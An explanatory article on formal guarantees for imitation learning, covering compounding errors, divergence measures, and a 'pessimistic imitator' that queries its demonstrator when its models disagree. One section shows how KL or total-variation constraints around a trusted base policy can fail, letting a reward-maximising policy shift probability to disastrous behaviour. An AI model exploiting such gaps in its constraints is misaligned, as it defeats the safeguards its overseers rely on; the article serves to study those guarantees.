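# Formal guarantees on how often an imitator does what its demonstrator would not, and how conditioning on outcomes undoes them

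## Learning from a demonstrator when mistakes cannot be undone

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to act from examples of a demonstrator's behaviour. The demonstrator is usually a person but can be another program. The learner, called the imitator, tries to choose each action with the same probability as the demonstrator would in the same situation. Robotics and autonomous driving have used imitation learning for decades, and it is now central to language modelling too. *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* (Viano, Moulin and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of distillation, in which a smaller language model learns to reproduce the outputs of a larger one.

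Part of the appeal of imitation learning is safety. A good enough copy of a sensible person should almost never do things that the person almost never does. *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (Cohen and Hutter, 2025) applies this argument to the extreme case of a program gaining total control over humanity. No human has ever done this, so a program that did would be a very poor imitation of a human, and an advanced imitator will probably be a good one. The argument depends on the imitator being good, but an imitator is at its worst early on, when it has learned little, and some early mistakes are permanent.

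### The travel agent

*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2022) illustrates the problem with an invented example. The demonstrator handles client relations at an expensive travel agency with three fussy clients. At each step, one client may want a restaurant for the night, the first with probability 1/4 and the other two with probability 1/16 each. She then tells the restaurant team whether the place should have plenty of vegetarian options, have a Michelin star, serve unfamiliar local specialties, and photograph well for Instagram. Clients like variety, so her answers differ from night to night. For each client and feature, she says yes with a fixed probability of 1/3, 2/3 or 1, but she works by intuition and could not write these numbers down. An imitator could save her time by handling some of the requests.

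Clients can quit, and they do not come back. A client leaves once the record of recommendations is more than 100 times as probable under some other set of four probabilities as under the right set. Suppose a client should get vegetarian options with probability 1/3, but the imitator recommends places that have them with probability 2/3. Against a rival set that has 2/3 for this feature, each recommendation with vegetarian options doubles the ratio and each one without them halves it, so on this feature alone the client leaves once those with outnumber those without by seven (2⁷ is 128). Five in a row with vegetarian options at the very start are also enough, because a rival set that has 1 for this feature makes them 3⁵, or 243, times as probable as the right set does. On average the client lasts about 20 requests. A client who always wants a Michelin star leaves after one recommendation without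 a star, because it has probability zero under the right set.

A *history* is everything done and observed up to a given moment, here the list of requests and answers so far. A *policy* is a rule that gives a probability for each possible action after each history. The demonstrator's intuition is one policy and the imitator's program is another. The *environment* is a rule that gives a probability for each possible observation after each history and action. Both rules may depend on the whole history, however long, so a client's reaction can depend on every restaurant since the first.

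A policy and an environment together give every history a probability, which is the product, over all steps, of the policy's probability for the action taken and the environment's probability for the observation that followed. An *event* is a set of possible histories, such as all those in which the second client has left by step 1,000, and its probability is the sum of those histories' probabilities. Replacing the demonstrator with the imitator changes only the policy's factors in these products. Every event therefore has two probabilities, one if the demonstrator acts throughout and one if the imitator runs. Clients hardly ever quit when the demonstrator is in charge, and the aim is to keep it that way when the imitator runs.

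### How small errors compound

The simplest way to imitate a demonstrator is behaviour cloning, which trains a model on demonstrations to predict the action taken in each situation, then lets the model act. The standard theory of supervised learning assumes that the situations a model meets in use come from the same distribution as its training data. Imitation breaks this assumption because the imitator's own actions determine which situations it meets next. For example, demonstrations from a driver who stays in the middle of the road do not show how to return from the edge. An imitator that drifts slightly to the right sees a view absent from its training data, so it is more likely to make another mistake and drifts further.

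*Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) showed that the loss from an imitator's mistakes can grow with the square of the length of the task. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) gives the bound in a convenient form. Suppose an episode lasts T steps, each step incurs a loss between 0 and 1, and the imitator errs with probability ε per step in the situations that the demonstrator meets. Then the imitator's expected total loss exceeds the demonstrator's by at most T²ε. Roughly, the first mistake can happen at any of T steps, with probability about ε at each, and the imitator may then go wrong at every remaining step, of which there are up to T. Some problems show this quadratic growth, so no bound that grows more slowly with T holds in general. With ε at one in a thousand and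 T at 100, the bound allows an extra loss of 10 out of a possible 100. With T at 1,000, it allows an extra loss of 1,000, which is the maximum possible, so it no longer guarantees anything.

Interactive training does better because the imitator also learns from the situations that its own errors produce. Ross and colleagues introduced an algorithm called DAgger (Dataset Aggregation), which first trains the imitator on a record of the demonstrator's actions. Then the imitator acts, and the demonstrator supplies the action she would have taken in each situation it reached. The algorithm adds these examples to the data, retrains the imitator, and repeats the cycle. DAgger outperformed earlier methods on a kart-racing game and on Super Mario Bros.

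The matching bound is uTε, with ε now measured in the situations that the imitator itself meets. Here u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the demonstrator takes over immediately afterwards. If she can recover within a few steps, u is a small constant and the error grows only in proportion to Tε. With u equal to 1, the allowance of 10 in the example above falls to 0.1. If she cannot recover, u may be as large as T, and the bound is then no better than the quadratic one. The travel agency is an example of the second case, because the demonstrator cannot bring back a client who has left. One wrong answer about a Michelin star therefore loses all of that client's future business.

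These bounds are more than fifteen years old, and later work has changed the explanation of why errors grow. Viano and colleagues cite a 2024 result by Foster and colleagues that the apparent gap between cloning and interactive training disappears when the learner can accurately represent the demonstrator's policy. The experiments in *To Distill or Decide?* (2025) are consistent with this. Cloning's performance depended strongly on the length of the task, more likely because the learner could not represent its expert than because it had too little data. Errors can grow faster in continuous control, such as setting the force of a robot's joints. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026) contains a theorem that the error can grow as 2 to the power of the number of steps, and *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential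 Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) reports a recent proof by Simchowitz and colleagues that changing the learning procedure alone cannot avoid this kind of exponential growth. Errors compound less when actions are discrete, as they are for a travel agent with sixteen possible answers, but that helps little if a single error cannot be undone.

### Environments that restart and environments that do not

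The bounds for episodes assume that after T steps the world starts over in a fresh copy drawn from the same source, and that the learner can have as many copies as it needs. DAgger, for example, repeatedly samples T-step runs. Cohen and colleagues found this assumption in all earlier formal work on imitation, and they call such environments restarting. A driving program is in a restarting environment if it gets a new car after every crash, but not if it has only one car.

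For some tasks, an agent can learn from its mistakes in an accurate simulator, where crashes do no harm. Cohen and colleagues give a harder example, a sales representative at a software company who emails potential clients. Nobody can start over with a real client, and Cohen and colleagues doubt that any simulation could anticipate the range of things such clients need.

Restarts matter so much because they let the learner learn from its mistakes. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) observe that nearly all of learning theory assumes, explicitly or implicitly, that the learner can recover from any error. Their "Heaven or Hell" problem shows what goes wrong when it can't. The learner has two actions, one leading to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. It can find out which is which only by trying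 one, and then it cannot go back. No algorithm can guarantee a good result here without further assumptions. Because the learner cannot safely get the information by experiment, Plaut and colleagues propose giving it a mentor to ask. An imitator already has such a mentor if it can still consult its demonstrator.

### Learning while acting

Most imitation learning has a training phase and then a deployment phase. In an environment that never restarts, deployment can become nothing like training, and the training data then lose their relevance. Cohen and colleagues therefore drop the division. Their imitator learns online, meaning while it acts, along one unbroken history. At each step it either picks the action itself or makes a *query*, in which it hands the current choice to the demonstrator and learns from what she does.

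The term "online learning" also has a broader use, which covers DAgger. In this sense, the learner commits to a policy in each round, suffers a loss, and may change the policy for the next round. But each round of DAgger is a batch of episodes, and the environment resets between rounds. The travel agent's imitator has to learn within a single history that never resets.

The drawback is that training never ends. The imitator can always query the demonstrator again, so the most one can hope for is that queries become rare. An imitator that queried at every step would match the demonstrator perfectly but save her no work. But queries are also its only source of information about her, because when the imitator answers a request by itself, the record doesn't show what she would have said.

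### Predicting the demonstrator from a list of models

To query at the right moments, an imitator needs to measure how unsure it is, which it can do with Bayesian prediction. The imitator starts with a list of models of the demonstrator, each a complete policy. For the travel agent, there are twelve pairs of client and feature with three possible probabilities each, which makes 3¹², or 531,441, models. Every model has a *prior weight*, the probability it receives before any data, and the weights sum to one. Each time the demonstrator makes a choice, the imitator multiplies every model's weight by the probability that model gave to the choice, then rescales the weights to sum to one. The result is each model's *posterior weight*. The *mixture* is the average of all the models' predictions, weighted by the models' current weights.

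Hutter (2007), in *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation*, uses a two-model case that fits the travel agency. A coin lands heads with probability either 1/3 or 2/3, and with no reason to prefer one model, each gets a prior weight of 1/2. Read "heads" as a yes to vegetarian options for one particular client. Before any data, the mixture gives a yes the probability

(1/2 × 1/3) + (1/2 × 2/3) = 1/2.

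Now the demonstrator says yes. The weights become 1/2 × 1/3 = 1/6 for the low model and 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3 for the high one, and after rescaling they are 1/3 and 2/3. The next prediction is

(1/3 × 1/3) + (2/3 × 2/3) = 5/9.

Each further yes doubles the odds in favour of the high model, and each no halves them. After seven yeses and three noes, the odds are 16 to 1. The high model then has a posterior weight of about 0.94, and the mixture's probability of another yes is about 0.65, close to the high model's 2/3. The low model's weight never reaches zero, because that model allows either answer. When a demonstrator acts partly at random, one cannot rule out a model after its first wrong prediction.

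Hutter reviews a general result behind this behaviour. If w(true) is the prior weight of the correct model, the mixture gives any sequence of data at least w(true) times its true probability, because the correct model is one of the terms in the average. The expected prediction error, measured as a squared distance and summed over all time, is therefore at most ln(1/w(true)), which is about 13.2 for 531,441 models with equal weights. Because this total is finite, the errors must shrink towards zero over time. The result requires that the correct model be on the list and that the predictor see every outcome, but an imitator sees the demonstrator's choice only when it queries.

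A further difficulty is that even an imitator with good data can predict well on average and still take the one action that matters. Take the client who always wants a Michelin star, and three models with equal prior weights under which the demonstrator says yes with probability 1/3, 2/3 or 1. After she has said yes five times, the correct model has a weight of about 0.88, but the mixture still gives "no star" a probability of about 4%. If training stops there and the imitator draws its answers from the mixture, it has a better than even chance of losing the client within twenty requests. Ten demonstrations instead of five cut the risk to about 0.6% per request, but over a long enough run the imitator still loses the client almost surely, which the demonstrator would never have done in this way.

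### Two questions

Suppose an imitator starts out not knowing how its demonstrator would act, in an environment that cannot be restarted. Can it ensure that any event that would be improbable if the demonstrator were acting stays improbable, while needing her help less and less? With a guarantee that covers every event, users would not have to list in advance the disasters they fear.

If the answer is yes, the other question is whether the bound on bad events still holds when the imitator is asked for results that the demonstrator rarely or never achieves. An imitator that stays close to the demonstrator also gets results close to hers, and the agency's owner may want better ones. For example, every client might be delighted in one month out of a hundred, and the owner might have the imitator act as the demonstrator would in those months.

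## What it can mean for an imitator to stay close

"Good imitation" can mean any of several guarantees, and some of them hold even for an imitator that causes disasters its demonstrator would almost never cause. To compare them over a fixed number of steps, we write D(B) for the probability of an event B if the demonstrator acts throughout and I(B) for its probability if the imitator runs. D(h) and I(h) are the corresponding probabilities of a single history h.

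We can test every guarantee on one example. Let B be the event that the travel agency loses all three clients in one week. B has probability one in a billion under the demonstrator and one in a thousand under the imitator, so the imitator makes it a million times as likely. Suppose the two differ in no other way, so that the relative probabilities among histories with B are the same under both, as are those among histories without B. Any other difference could only add to the distances below.

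### Average loss and total variation distance

Most imitation theory gives each history a loss L with a known maximum, say 1, and promises that the imitator's expected loss is not much above the demonstrator's:

E_I[L] − E_D[L] ≤ ε.

If L is 1 when B happens and 0 otherwise, the extra loss in the test case is just under 0.001. An imitator that raised the probability of an ordinary mishap from 10% to 10.1% would have about the same extra loss, if L were also 1 for that mishap.

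An imitator never sees the loss function, so a useful bound should hold for all of them. This leads to the total variation distance, which is the largest gap in probability on any event:

TV(I, D) = max over B of |I(B) − D(B)| = ½ Σ |I(h) − D(h)|.

The two promises are equivalent. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) note in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* that if total reward always lies between 0 and 1, the most reward an imitator can lose relative to its demonstrator, over all such reward functions, is exactly the total variation distance. In the test case this distance is 0.001, well below a promised limit of 0.01.

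Cohen and colleagues want a bound on rare events instead, because harm may have no upper limit. If B does a billion units of harm, it adds 1 unit to the demonstrator's expected loss and a million to the imitator's. People accept a one-in-ten chance of things going wrong, but they keep the chance of most devastating events well below 1%. A rise from 1% to 2% should therefore worry us much less than a rise from one in a billion to 1%, even though both are increases of about one percentage point. If the demonstrator gives an event probability zero, she may have an arbitrarily good reason for doing so.

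This argument assumes that the demonstrator's probabilities indicate what is at stake, but they often don't. She may never recommend a certain restaurant simply because she has not heard of it. A bound on rare events restricts harmless novelties as much as disasters.

### A bounded factor on every event

The promise that answers the objection about unlimited harm is a *bounded-factor guarantee*:

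I(B) ≤ c × D(B) for every event B.

With c equal to 10, the imitator could raise the probability of B to at most one in a hundred million. The test case violates the guarantee for any c below a million. Any event that is impossible under the demonstrator is also impossible under the imitator. The guarantee also implies that E_I[L] ≤ c × E_D[L] for every nonnegative loss L, even if L is unbounded.

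The guarantee is weak for common events. With c equal to 10, something that happens 10% of the time under the demonstrator may be certain under the imitator. The guarantee is also very hard to achieve. The environment's factors cancel in the ratio I(h)/D(h), so the ratio is the product, over all steps, of the imitator's probability for the action taken divided by the demonstrator's. If the imitator overestimates that probability by only 1% at each of 1,000 steps, the product is about 21,000.

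The bounded factor is therefore best seen as an ideal. A weaker promise adds a slip s:

I(B) ≤ c × D(B) + s for every event B.

The slip s hardly matters for events much more common than s, but it makes up nearly the whole bound for events much rarer than s. With c = 2 and s = 0.001, the test case satisfies the promise. The bound Cohen and colleagues prove for their own imitator is a different compromise. It tends to zero as D(B) does, though slowly, and apart from a small chance that the imitator stops giving the true model significant weight.

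### The two directions of KL divergence

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is an average of the logarithm of a probability ratio. There are two versions, depending on which distribution supplies the average:

KL(D‖I) = Σ D(h) ln(D(h)/I(h))

KL(I‖D) = Σ I(h) ln(I(h)/D(h))

The first averages over what the demonstrator does and is large when the imitator gives too little probability to some of it. The second averages over what the imitator does and is large when the imitator does things the demonstrator rarely does.

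In the test case, B contributes almost nothing to KL(D‖I), because its logarithm is weighted by D(B), which is one in a billion. The total is about 0.001, nearly all of it from the histories without B, which are slightly less likely under I than under D. In KL(I‖D), B contributes 0.001 × ln(1,000,000), or about 0.0138, and the other histories subtract about 0.001. The table compares the guarantees with I(B) fixed at one in a thousand.

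| Measure | D(B) is one in a billion | D(B) is zero |
|---|---|---|
| Extra average loss, with a loss of 1 for B | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Total variation distance | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| KL(D‖I) | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| KL(I‖D) | 0.013 | infinite |
| Smallest factor c that holds | 1,000,000 | infinite |
| Smallest slip s that holds with c = 2 | 0.001 | 0.001 |

Only KL(I‖D) and the bounded factor distinguish the test case from a small change in a common event, and KL(I‖D) depends only on the logarithm of the ratio between the imitator's and demonstrator's probabilities. If KL(I‖D) is at most 1, an event that the demonstrator causes one time in a billion can still have a probability of about 6% under the imitator. Bounding the factor at e (about 2.7) also keeps KL(I‖D) at or below 1, but it holds the same event below three in a billion. If instead KL(D‖I) is at most 1, the imitator can cause an event that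 the demonstrator never causes up to 63% of the time.

Unfortunately, ordinary training minimises KL(D‖I). The usual objective is the log loss, which is ln(1/p) when the demonstrator takes an action to which the policy gave probability p. *Autoregressive Learning in Joint KL* (Xu, Yuan and Zhan, 2026) explains why minimising the expected log loss is the same as minimising KL(D‖I). It also uses the chain rule for KL, by which KL(D‖I) equals the sum over steps of the divergence between the two policies' next-action distributions, averaged over the histories the demonstrator reaches. The imitator's behaviour in situations the demonstrator never reaches adds nothing to this sum. Training therefore ensures that the imitator gives probability to what the demonstrator does, but not that it does nothing else.

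For example, the Bayesian mixture has a bounded-factor guarantee only in the wrong direction. It gives B at least w(true) times the demonstrator's probability, so D(B) ≤ I(B)/w(true). With 531,441 equally weighted models of the travel agent, anything she does is at most 531,441 times less likely under the mixture. But I(B)/D(B) has no such limit. If a wrong model has a weight of 0.001 and gives B a probability of 1, the mixture gives B a probability of at least 0.001, however small D(B) is.

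### Staying close to a copy

Keeping a policy close to the imitator in the safer direction does not necessarily repair this. Developers do something similar when they train a language model for reward and penalise its KL divergence from a model that imitates people. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) show in *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* that a policy can be close to an imitator without being close to the demonstrator. This is possible because KL divergence does not obey the triangle inequality, which ensures for ordinary distances that two points near a third are also near each other.

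Their proof of Proposition 1 uses coins. The trusted demonstrator is a coin that never lands heads, and the learned copy lands heads with probability 0.005. The new policy is identical to the copy, so KL(new‖copy) is zero. The copy also does well by the standard of its training, since KL(demonstrator‖copy) is ln(1/0.995), or about 0.005. But KL(new‖demonstrator) is infinite, because the new policy sometimes lands heads and the demonstrator never does. Lowering the copy's probability of heads brings KL(demonstrator‖copy) closer to zero, but KL(new‖demonstrator) stays infinite as long as that probability is above zero.

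Theorem 2 of the same paper shows that total variation distance is worse for this purpose, even though it does obey the triangle inequality. If an optimiser chooses the policy with the highest expected reward within a given total variation distance of a base policy, it raises the probability only of actions with the highest attainable expected reward.

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the best policy within the limit made a second-best action more likely. Moving a little of that extra probability to a best action would keep the policy within the limit, because removing the excess lowers the distance by as much as adding it elsewhere can raise it. The new policy would earn more reward, so the first was not the best. If the highest reward comes from behaviour that the designers would hate, then all the probability that moves goes to that behaviour, even if the base policy is the demonstrator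 herself and not a copy.

Total variation distance counts an extra 0.001 of probability the same whichever event it is added to. KL(new‖base) is about 2,300 times as large when an event's probability rises from one in a billion to one in a thousand as when it rises from 10% to 10.1%, and it is infinite when the new policy gives any probability to an event that is impossible under the base policy. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues therefore prefer KL in this direction, provided the base policy is safe.

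### What log-loss training guarantees

The modern theory of plain log-loss imitation starts from Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*. It uses the squared Hellinger distance,

H²(I, D) = Σ (√I(h) − √D(h))²,

which is the same in both directions and never exceeds 2, even where a probability ratio is infinite. In the test case it is again about 0.001. Suppose the true demonstrator is one of M policies on a list, and the learner picks the policy with the smallest log loss on n complete demonstrations. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ,

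H²(I, D) ≤ 2 ln(M/δ)/n.

The length of the task does not appear in this bound. The extra loss shrinks in proportion to 1/n if the demonstrator is deterministic, but generally only as 1/√n if she acts partly at random.

The bound also says something about single events. The difference between √I(B) and √D(B) is at most the square root of H²(I, D), and it follows that

I(B) ≤ 2 × D(B) + 2 × H²(I, D).

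Foster and colleagues use an inequality of this form in their proofs. It allows a factor of 2 plus a slip. It also holds with I and D exchanged, so it limits the ratio in both directions, but only for probabilities down to the size of the slip. For the travel agent's 531,441 models and δ equal to 0.01, the slip is about 71/n. Reducing it to one in a thousand takes about 71,000 demonstrations, and reducing it to one in a billion takes about 71 billion. Each demonstration must be a full-length record that starts afresh, which an environment that never restarts cannot supply.

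Work on *coverage* proves better rates for a weaker requirement. *The Coverage Principle* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) defines the coverage profile as the probability that the demonstrator gives a response for which D/I is at least N. (The demonstrator here is the source of a language model's training text.) The profile matters for methods that draw many responses from a model and keep the best, which fail if the model almost never produces a good one. KL(D‖I) is the mean of ln(D/I), so a small KL implies good coverage. For N above e, the profile at N is at most KL(D‖I)/(ln N − 1).

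The reverse does not hold, because coverage can be good even when KL(D‖I) is infinite. Suppose the demonstrator gives a certain response with probability one in a thousand, and 100 training examples do not include it. The model with the smallest log loss on those examples gives it probability zero, so KL(D‖I) is infinite, but the failure of coverage is only one in a thousand. Chen and colleagues prove that log-loss training achieves good coverage in general, with a bound that does not explicitly depend on the length of the response. In their experiments on a graph-reasoning task, KL at the end of training grew in proportion to length, while coverage did not get worse.

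This limits how much less likely the imitator is than the demonstrator to do something, but someone worried about disasters needs a limit on how much more likely it is. Omitting a rare action is usually harmless. The test case has a perfect profile for every N of 2 or more, because D/I is one in a million on B and about 1.001 everywhere else. Even an imitator that caused a disaster in half of all episodes, and copied the demonstrator exactly in the rest, would have a perfect profile for every N above 2.

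All these results assume that the list contains the true demonstrator. Rohatgi and colleagues study what happens when it does not. Suppose the best policy on the list is at a squared Hellinger distance of ε² from her. Log-loss training can then produce a policy whose squared distance from her is of the order of ε²T, where T is the length of the task. Their upper bound also grows in proportion to T, and it requires a limit on how many times more probable an action can be under the demonstrator than under any model. They also prove that methods that fit one step at a time cannot avoid this growth in general. A different estimator, which compares whole histories, avoids it but is impractical to compute.

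Xu and colleagues find that this growth depends on the choice of measure. Under KL(D‖I), the learner's divergence is at most a constant multiple of the best available policy's, plus an error that grows in proportion to T but shrinks with more data. This result is encouraging for language modelling, but its assumption and its guarantee both limit D/I, so a model can satisfy the guarantee while giving a high probability to something the demonstrator never does.

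An imitator can learn about the other side of the ratio through interactive training like DAgger's. Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, study a demonstrator who makes a random error with probability η at each step. The imitator aims to match how she would perform without the errors. If it learns only from her records, the number of demonstrations it needs can grow exponentially with T. With an error rate of 1% and 1,000 steps, only about one record in 23,000 would contain no errors. If the imitator can query her along its own histories, the number grows only polynomially. In tests on modular addition and school mathematics problems, a method based on such queries clearly beat learning from fixed records when the demonstrator was noisy. But the guarantee is still about the expected value of a reward with an upper limit, so it allows a slip.

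No algorithm can remove the slip if the learner must always act by itself. Suppose one kind of request comes up in one episode in a thousand. The demonstrator always answers it the same way, but the answer is yes under one model on the list and no under another. There is about a 90% chance that a hundred demonstrations contain no such request, in which case the learner has to guess. For at least one of the two possible demonstrators, its guess is wrong at least half the time. In each episode, it therefore has at least a one in two thousand chance of doing something that demonstrator would never do. The learner would not have to guess if it could hand the request to the demonstrator.

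## An imitator that acts only where its models agree

The imitator that Cohen and colleagues designed can hand such a request over to the demonstrator. It considers several plausible models of her at once, acts alone only to the extent that they agree, and otherwise queries her. *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, a 2021 post announcing the work, describes this as asking for help when plausible models disagree about probabilities. The learner is called the *pessimistic imitator* because it assumes the lowest plausible probability for every action.

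### The rule

At each step the imitator does the following.

1. It computes every model's posterior weight from the queried steps only.
2. It ranks the models by posterior weight, breaking ties arbitrarily.
3. It keeps a model if the model's weight is at least α times the summed weight of that model and all those ranked above it. The models it keeps form the *top set*.
4. It gives each action the lowest probability that any model in the top set gives it.
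5. These minimums add up to one or less. With the probability left over, it queries, and the demonstrator picks the action.

If T is the top set and m(a) is the probability that model m gives to action a, the last two steps are

P(imitator plays a by itself) = min over m in T of m(a)

P(query) = 1 − Σ over a of [min over m in T of m(a)].

The imitator does not use its own actions to update the weights on its models, because those actions are not evidence about the demonstrator. If it did, it would count each guess as evidence for the models that produced it.

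The *caution parameter* α lies between 0 and 1. The highest-ranked model always passes the test, and once a model fails, every model below it fails too, because weights decrease down the ranking while the sum grows. The model in nth place can have at most 1/n of the sum, so the top set never holds more than 1/α models. This limit matters most at the start. With 531,441 equally weighted models and α at 0.01, the imitator would keep 100 models chosen by an arbitrary tie-break, almost certainly excluding the true one. So α has to be well below the prior weight of the true model.

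Keeping every model forever would not work either. When the demonstrator acts partly at random, most wrong models never reach a weight of zero, and some of them would always disagree with the rest, so the imitator would never stop querying.

### A case with three models

Suppose there are two actions, a and b, and three models, each named after the probability it gives to a. With α = 0.2, the test gives the following results.

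| Model | Posterior weight | Probability of a | Probability of b | Weight needed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% model | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.12 | kept |
| 60% model | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.18 | kept |
| 0% model | 0.1 | 0 | 1 | 0.20 | dropped |

The lowest probability of a among the kept models is 0.6, and the lowest probability of b is 0.1. The imitator therefore plays a with probability 0.6, plays b with probability 0.1, and queries with probability 0.3.

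If the 60% model is true, the total probability of a, counting the times the demonstrator plays it after a query, is

0.6 + (0.3 × 0.6) = 0.78,

which is 1.3 times the true 0.6. The total for b is 0.1 + (0.3 × 0.4) = 0.22, well below the true 0.4. If the 90% model is true, b has the larger excess, at 0.13 against a true 0.1, which is again a factor of 1.3. The factor is always at most one plus the query probability. A minimum over the top set cannot exceed the true model's probability if the true model is in the set, and queries add only the query probability times the true probability. The theorems about rare events start from this inequality.

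Now suppose the 0% model is true. The demonstrator never plays a, but the imitator plays it 60% of the time, so no finite multiple of the demonstrator's probability bounds the imitator's. If the same situation keeps recurring, the weights don't change until the first query, because the imitator learns nothing from its own actions. At each step it is twice as likely to play a as to query, so it plays a before its first query with probability 2/3.

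If the imitator happens to ask first, the demonstrator plays b. The weights become about 0.21 for the 90% model, 0.43 for the 60% model and 0.36 for the 0% model. All three now pass the test, so the minimum probability for a is zero. Further answers of b only increase the 0% model's weight, so the imitator never plays a again. One query would have prevented the mistake, but the imitator isn't guaranteed to ask in time.

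If α had been 0.1 instead of 0.2, the top set would have included the 0% model from the beginning, and the imitator would have played b with probability 0.1 and queried with probability 0.9. If the 0% model is false, this much querying would not last long, because that model's weight falls to zero the first time the demonstrator plays a.

A large α can also end the learning too early. If α is 0.2 again and the 60% model is true, the imitator might query twice and see the demonstrator play a both times, which has a probability of 0.36. The 60% model's weight is then about 0.18, so the imitator drops it and keeps only the 90% model. With one model left there can be no disagreement, so the query probability is zero. The imitator gets no new data, its weights never change again, and it keeps playing a with probability 0.9. That is only 1.5 times the demonstrator's probability at each step, but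 the factor multiplies over steps.

### Why the minimum

The imitator could instead average the kept models by weight, as the Bayesian mixture does. In the example, this gives b a probability of 0.2, twice the true value if the 90% model is right. The problem is worse when the true model rules an action out. If the average includes all three models, a has a probability of 0.72 even though one of them gives it zero, whereas the minimum over the three is zero.

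A wrong model can raise an average far above the true probability, but it can only lower a minimum, which leads to more queries. As long as the true model is also in the top set, a wrong model there takes up some of the demonstrator's time but does not make the imitator do anything she wouldn't. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues sum up staying close to a Bayesian average as "Don't do anything [that you know] I would never do", and staying close to the pessimistic imitator as "Don't do anything I might never do".

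An imitator could also draw one model at random according to its weight and act as that model predicts. For a single step, this gives the same action probabilities as the average, so it has the same flaw. Keeping the same model for later steps would be worse, because one bad draw could determine the imitator's actions for the whole run. The pessimistic imitator instead draws an action directly, using only the probability that all the kept models agree on.

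The minimum rule adapts an idea from *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020), which describes a reward-seeking agent that plans for the worst case among its models of the world.

### The travel agency

Cohen and colleagues ran the imitator on the travel agency, giving all 531,441 models equal prior weight and setting α to 10⁻¹⁴. This is nearly 200 million times smaller than the true model's prior weight, a more cautious setting than the "few orders of magnitude" they recommend. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, with different random seeds, the imitator averaged 486.75 ± 52.63 queries per run, and no client quit. A client makes a request at three steps in eight, or about 12,300 times per run, and the imitator answered about 96% of these requests by itself.

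At the first request, the imitator queries the demonstrator with probability 80/81. Every model is in the top set, and for each feature some model assigns probability 1 to yes, so any answer containing a no has a minimum probability of zero across the models. Only four yeses have a positive minimum, which is (1/3)⁴, or 1/81. Likewise, the imitator cannot recommend a place without a Michelin star to the client who always wants one, as long as the top set includes a model that assigns probability 1 to a star.

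The experiment is more useful as an illustration than as a test. Twenty runs without a loss are consistent, at 95% confidence, with a true risk of up to about 14% per run. The setup also guaranteed that the true demonstrator was on the list.

Cohen and colleagues illustrate the rule with a table of the weights at step 1,000 of one run. Their example uses the second client and one possible answer: few vegetarian options, a Michelin star, no unfamiliar local specialties, and a place that photographs well. For this client, the true probabilities of a yes on these four features are 2/3, 1, 1/3 and 1, so the demonstrator gives this answer with probability 1/3 × 1 × 2/3 × 1, or 0.222. Models in the top set give it five different probabilities.

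| Probabilities of a yes (vegetarian, star, local, photogenic) | Probability of the answer |
|---|---|
| 2/3, 1, 2/3, 1 | 0.111 |
| 2/3, 2/3, 1/3, 1 | 0.148 |
| 2/3, 1, 1/3, 1 (true) | 0.222 |
| 1/3, 2/3, 1/3, 1 | 0.296 |
| 1/3, 1, 1/3, 1 | 0.444 |

The imitator uses 0.111, half the true value. This number comes from a model that is wrong about local specialties. The model's weight is about one four-millionth of the true model's, but with α at 10⁻¹⁴ it is still in the top set. A model wrong about both local specialties and Michelin stars would lower the minimum to 0.074, but its weight, about 3 × 10⁻¹⁵, is just too small to be included.

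Applying the minimum rule to all sixteen answers, with the weights in the same table, gives the chance that a request from each client at that moment would lead to a query. The chance is about 44% for the first client, who makes requests four times as often as either of the others. It is 63% for the second client, about whom the demonstrator has answered 44 queries, and 86% for the third, about whom the demonstrator has answered only 18.

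A rough calculation also explains the total number of queries. Take a feature with a true probability of 1/3 and a rival model that puts it at 2/3. Each no halves the rival's relative weight and each yes doubles it. Noes are twice as common, so on average the weight halves once every three answers. Getting from 1 to 10⁻¹⁴ takes about 46.5 halvings, or about 140 answers. Three clients therefore need about 420 answers, and somewhat more in practice because the imitator has to wait for each client's slowest feature. On this reasoning, an α of 10⁻⁷ would need only about half as many queries. Extra caution required relatively few extra queries in this example because the demonstrator's answers separate the models quickly.

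### Why queries become rare but stay well timed

The imitator is likely to query the demonstrator only when the kept models disagree, which is also when the demonstrator's answer is most useful for identifying which of them are wrong. The models that caused the query tend to lose weight, and they eventually drop out of the top set, so queries become rarer.

The query probability depends on how much the kept models disagree about the present choice, not on the step number, so it can rise again. Suppose the third client made no requests until step 10,000. By then the imitator would be handling the other two clients without help, but it would have no data on her. All 81 possible sets of probabilities for her would still have equal weight, so at her first request the query probability would be 80/81 again. An imitator that trained for 10,000 steps and then stopped learning would have to guess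 how to handle that request.

How well the imitator times its questions depends on which models are in the top set. If those models all agree on an action that the demonstrator would never take, the imitator takes it without asking, as it might have if the 0% model had been missing.

### Running it with large models

The travel agency example is easy to compute because its features are independent, so twelve tables of three numbers each give the weights of all 531,441 models. A realistic demonstrator has no such structure. For the general case, Cohen and colleagues suggest a list of all programs that compute a policy in linear time, with more prior weight on shorter programs. The time limit makes the imitator computable in principle, but there are more than 10³⁰ programs of up to 100 bits, and a useful model of a person would be far longer.

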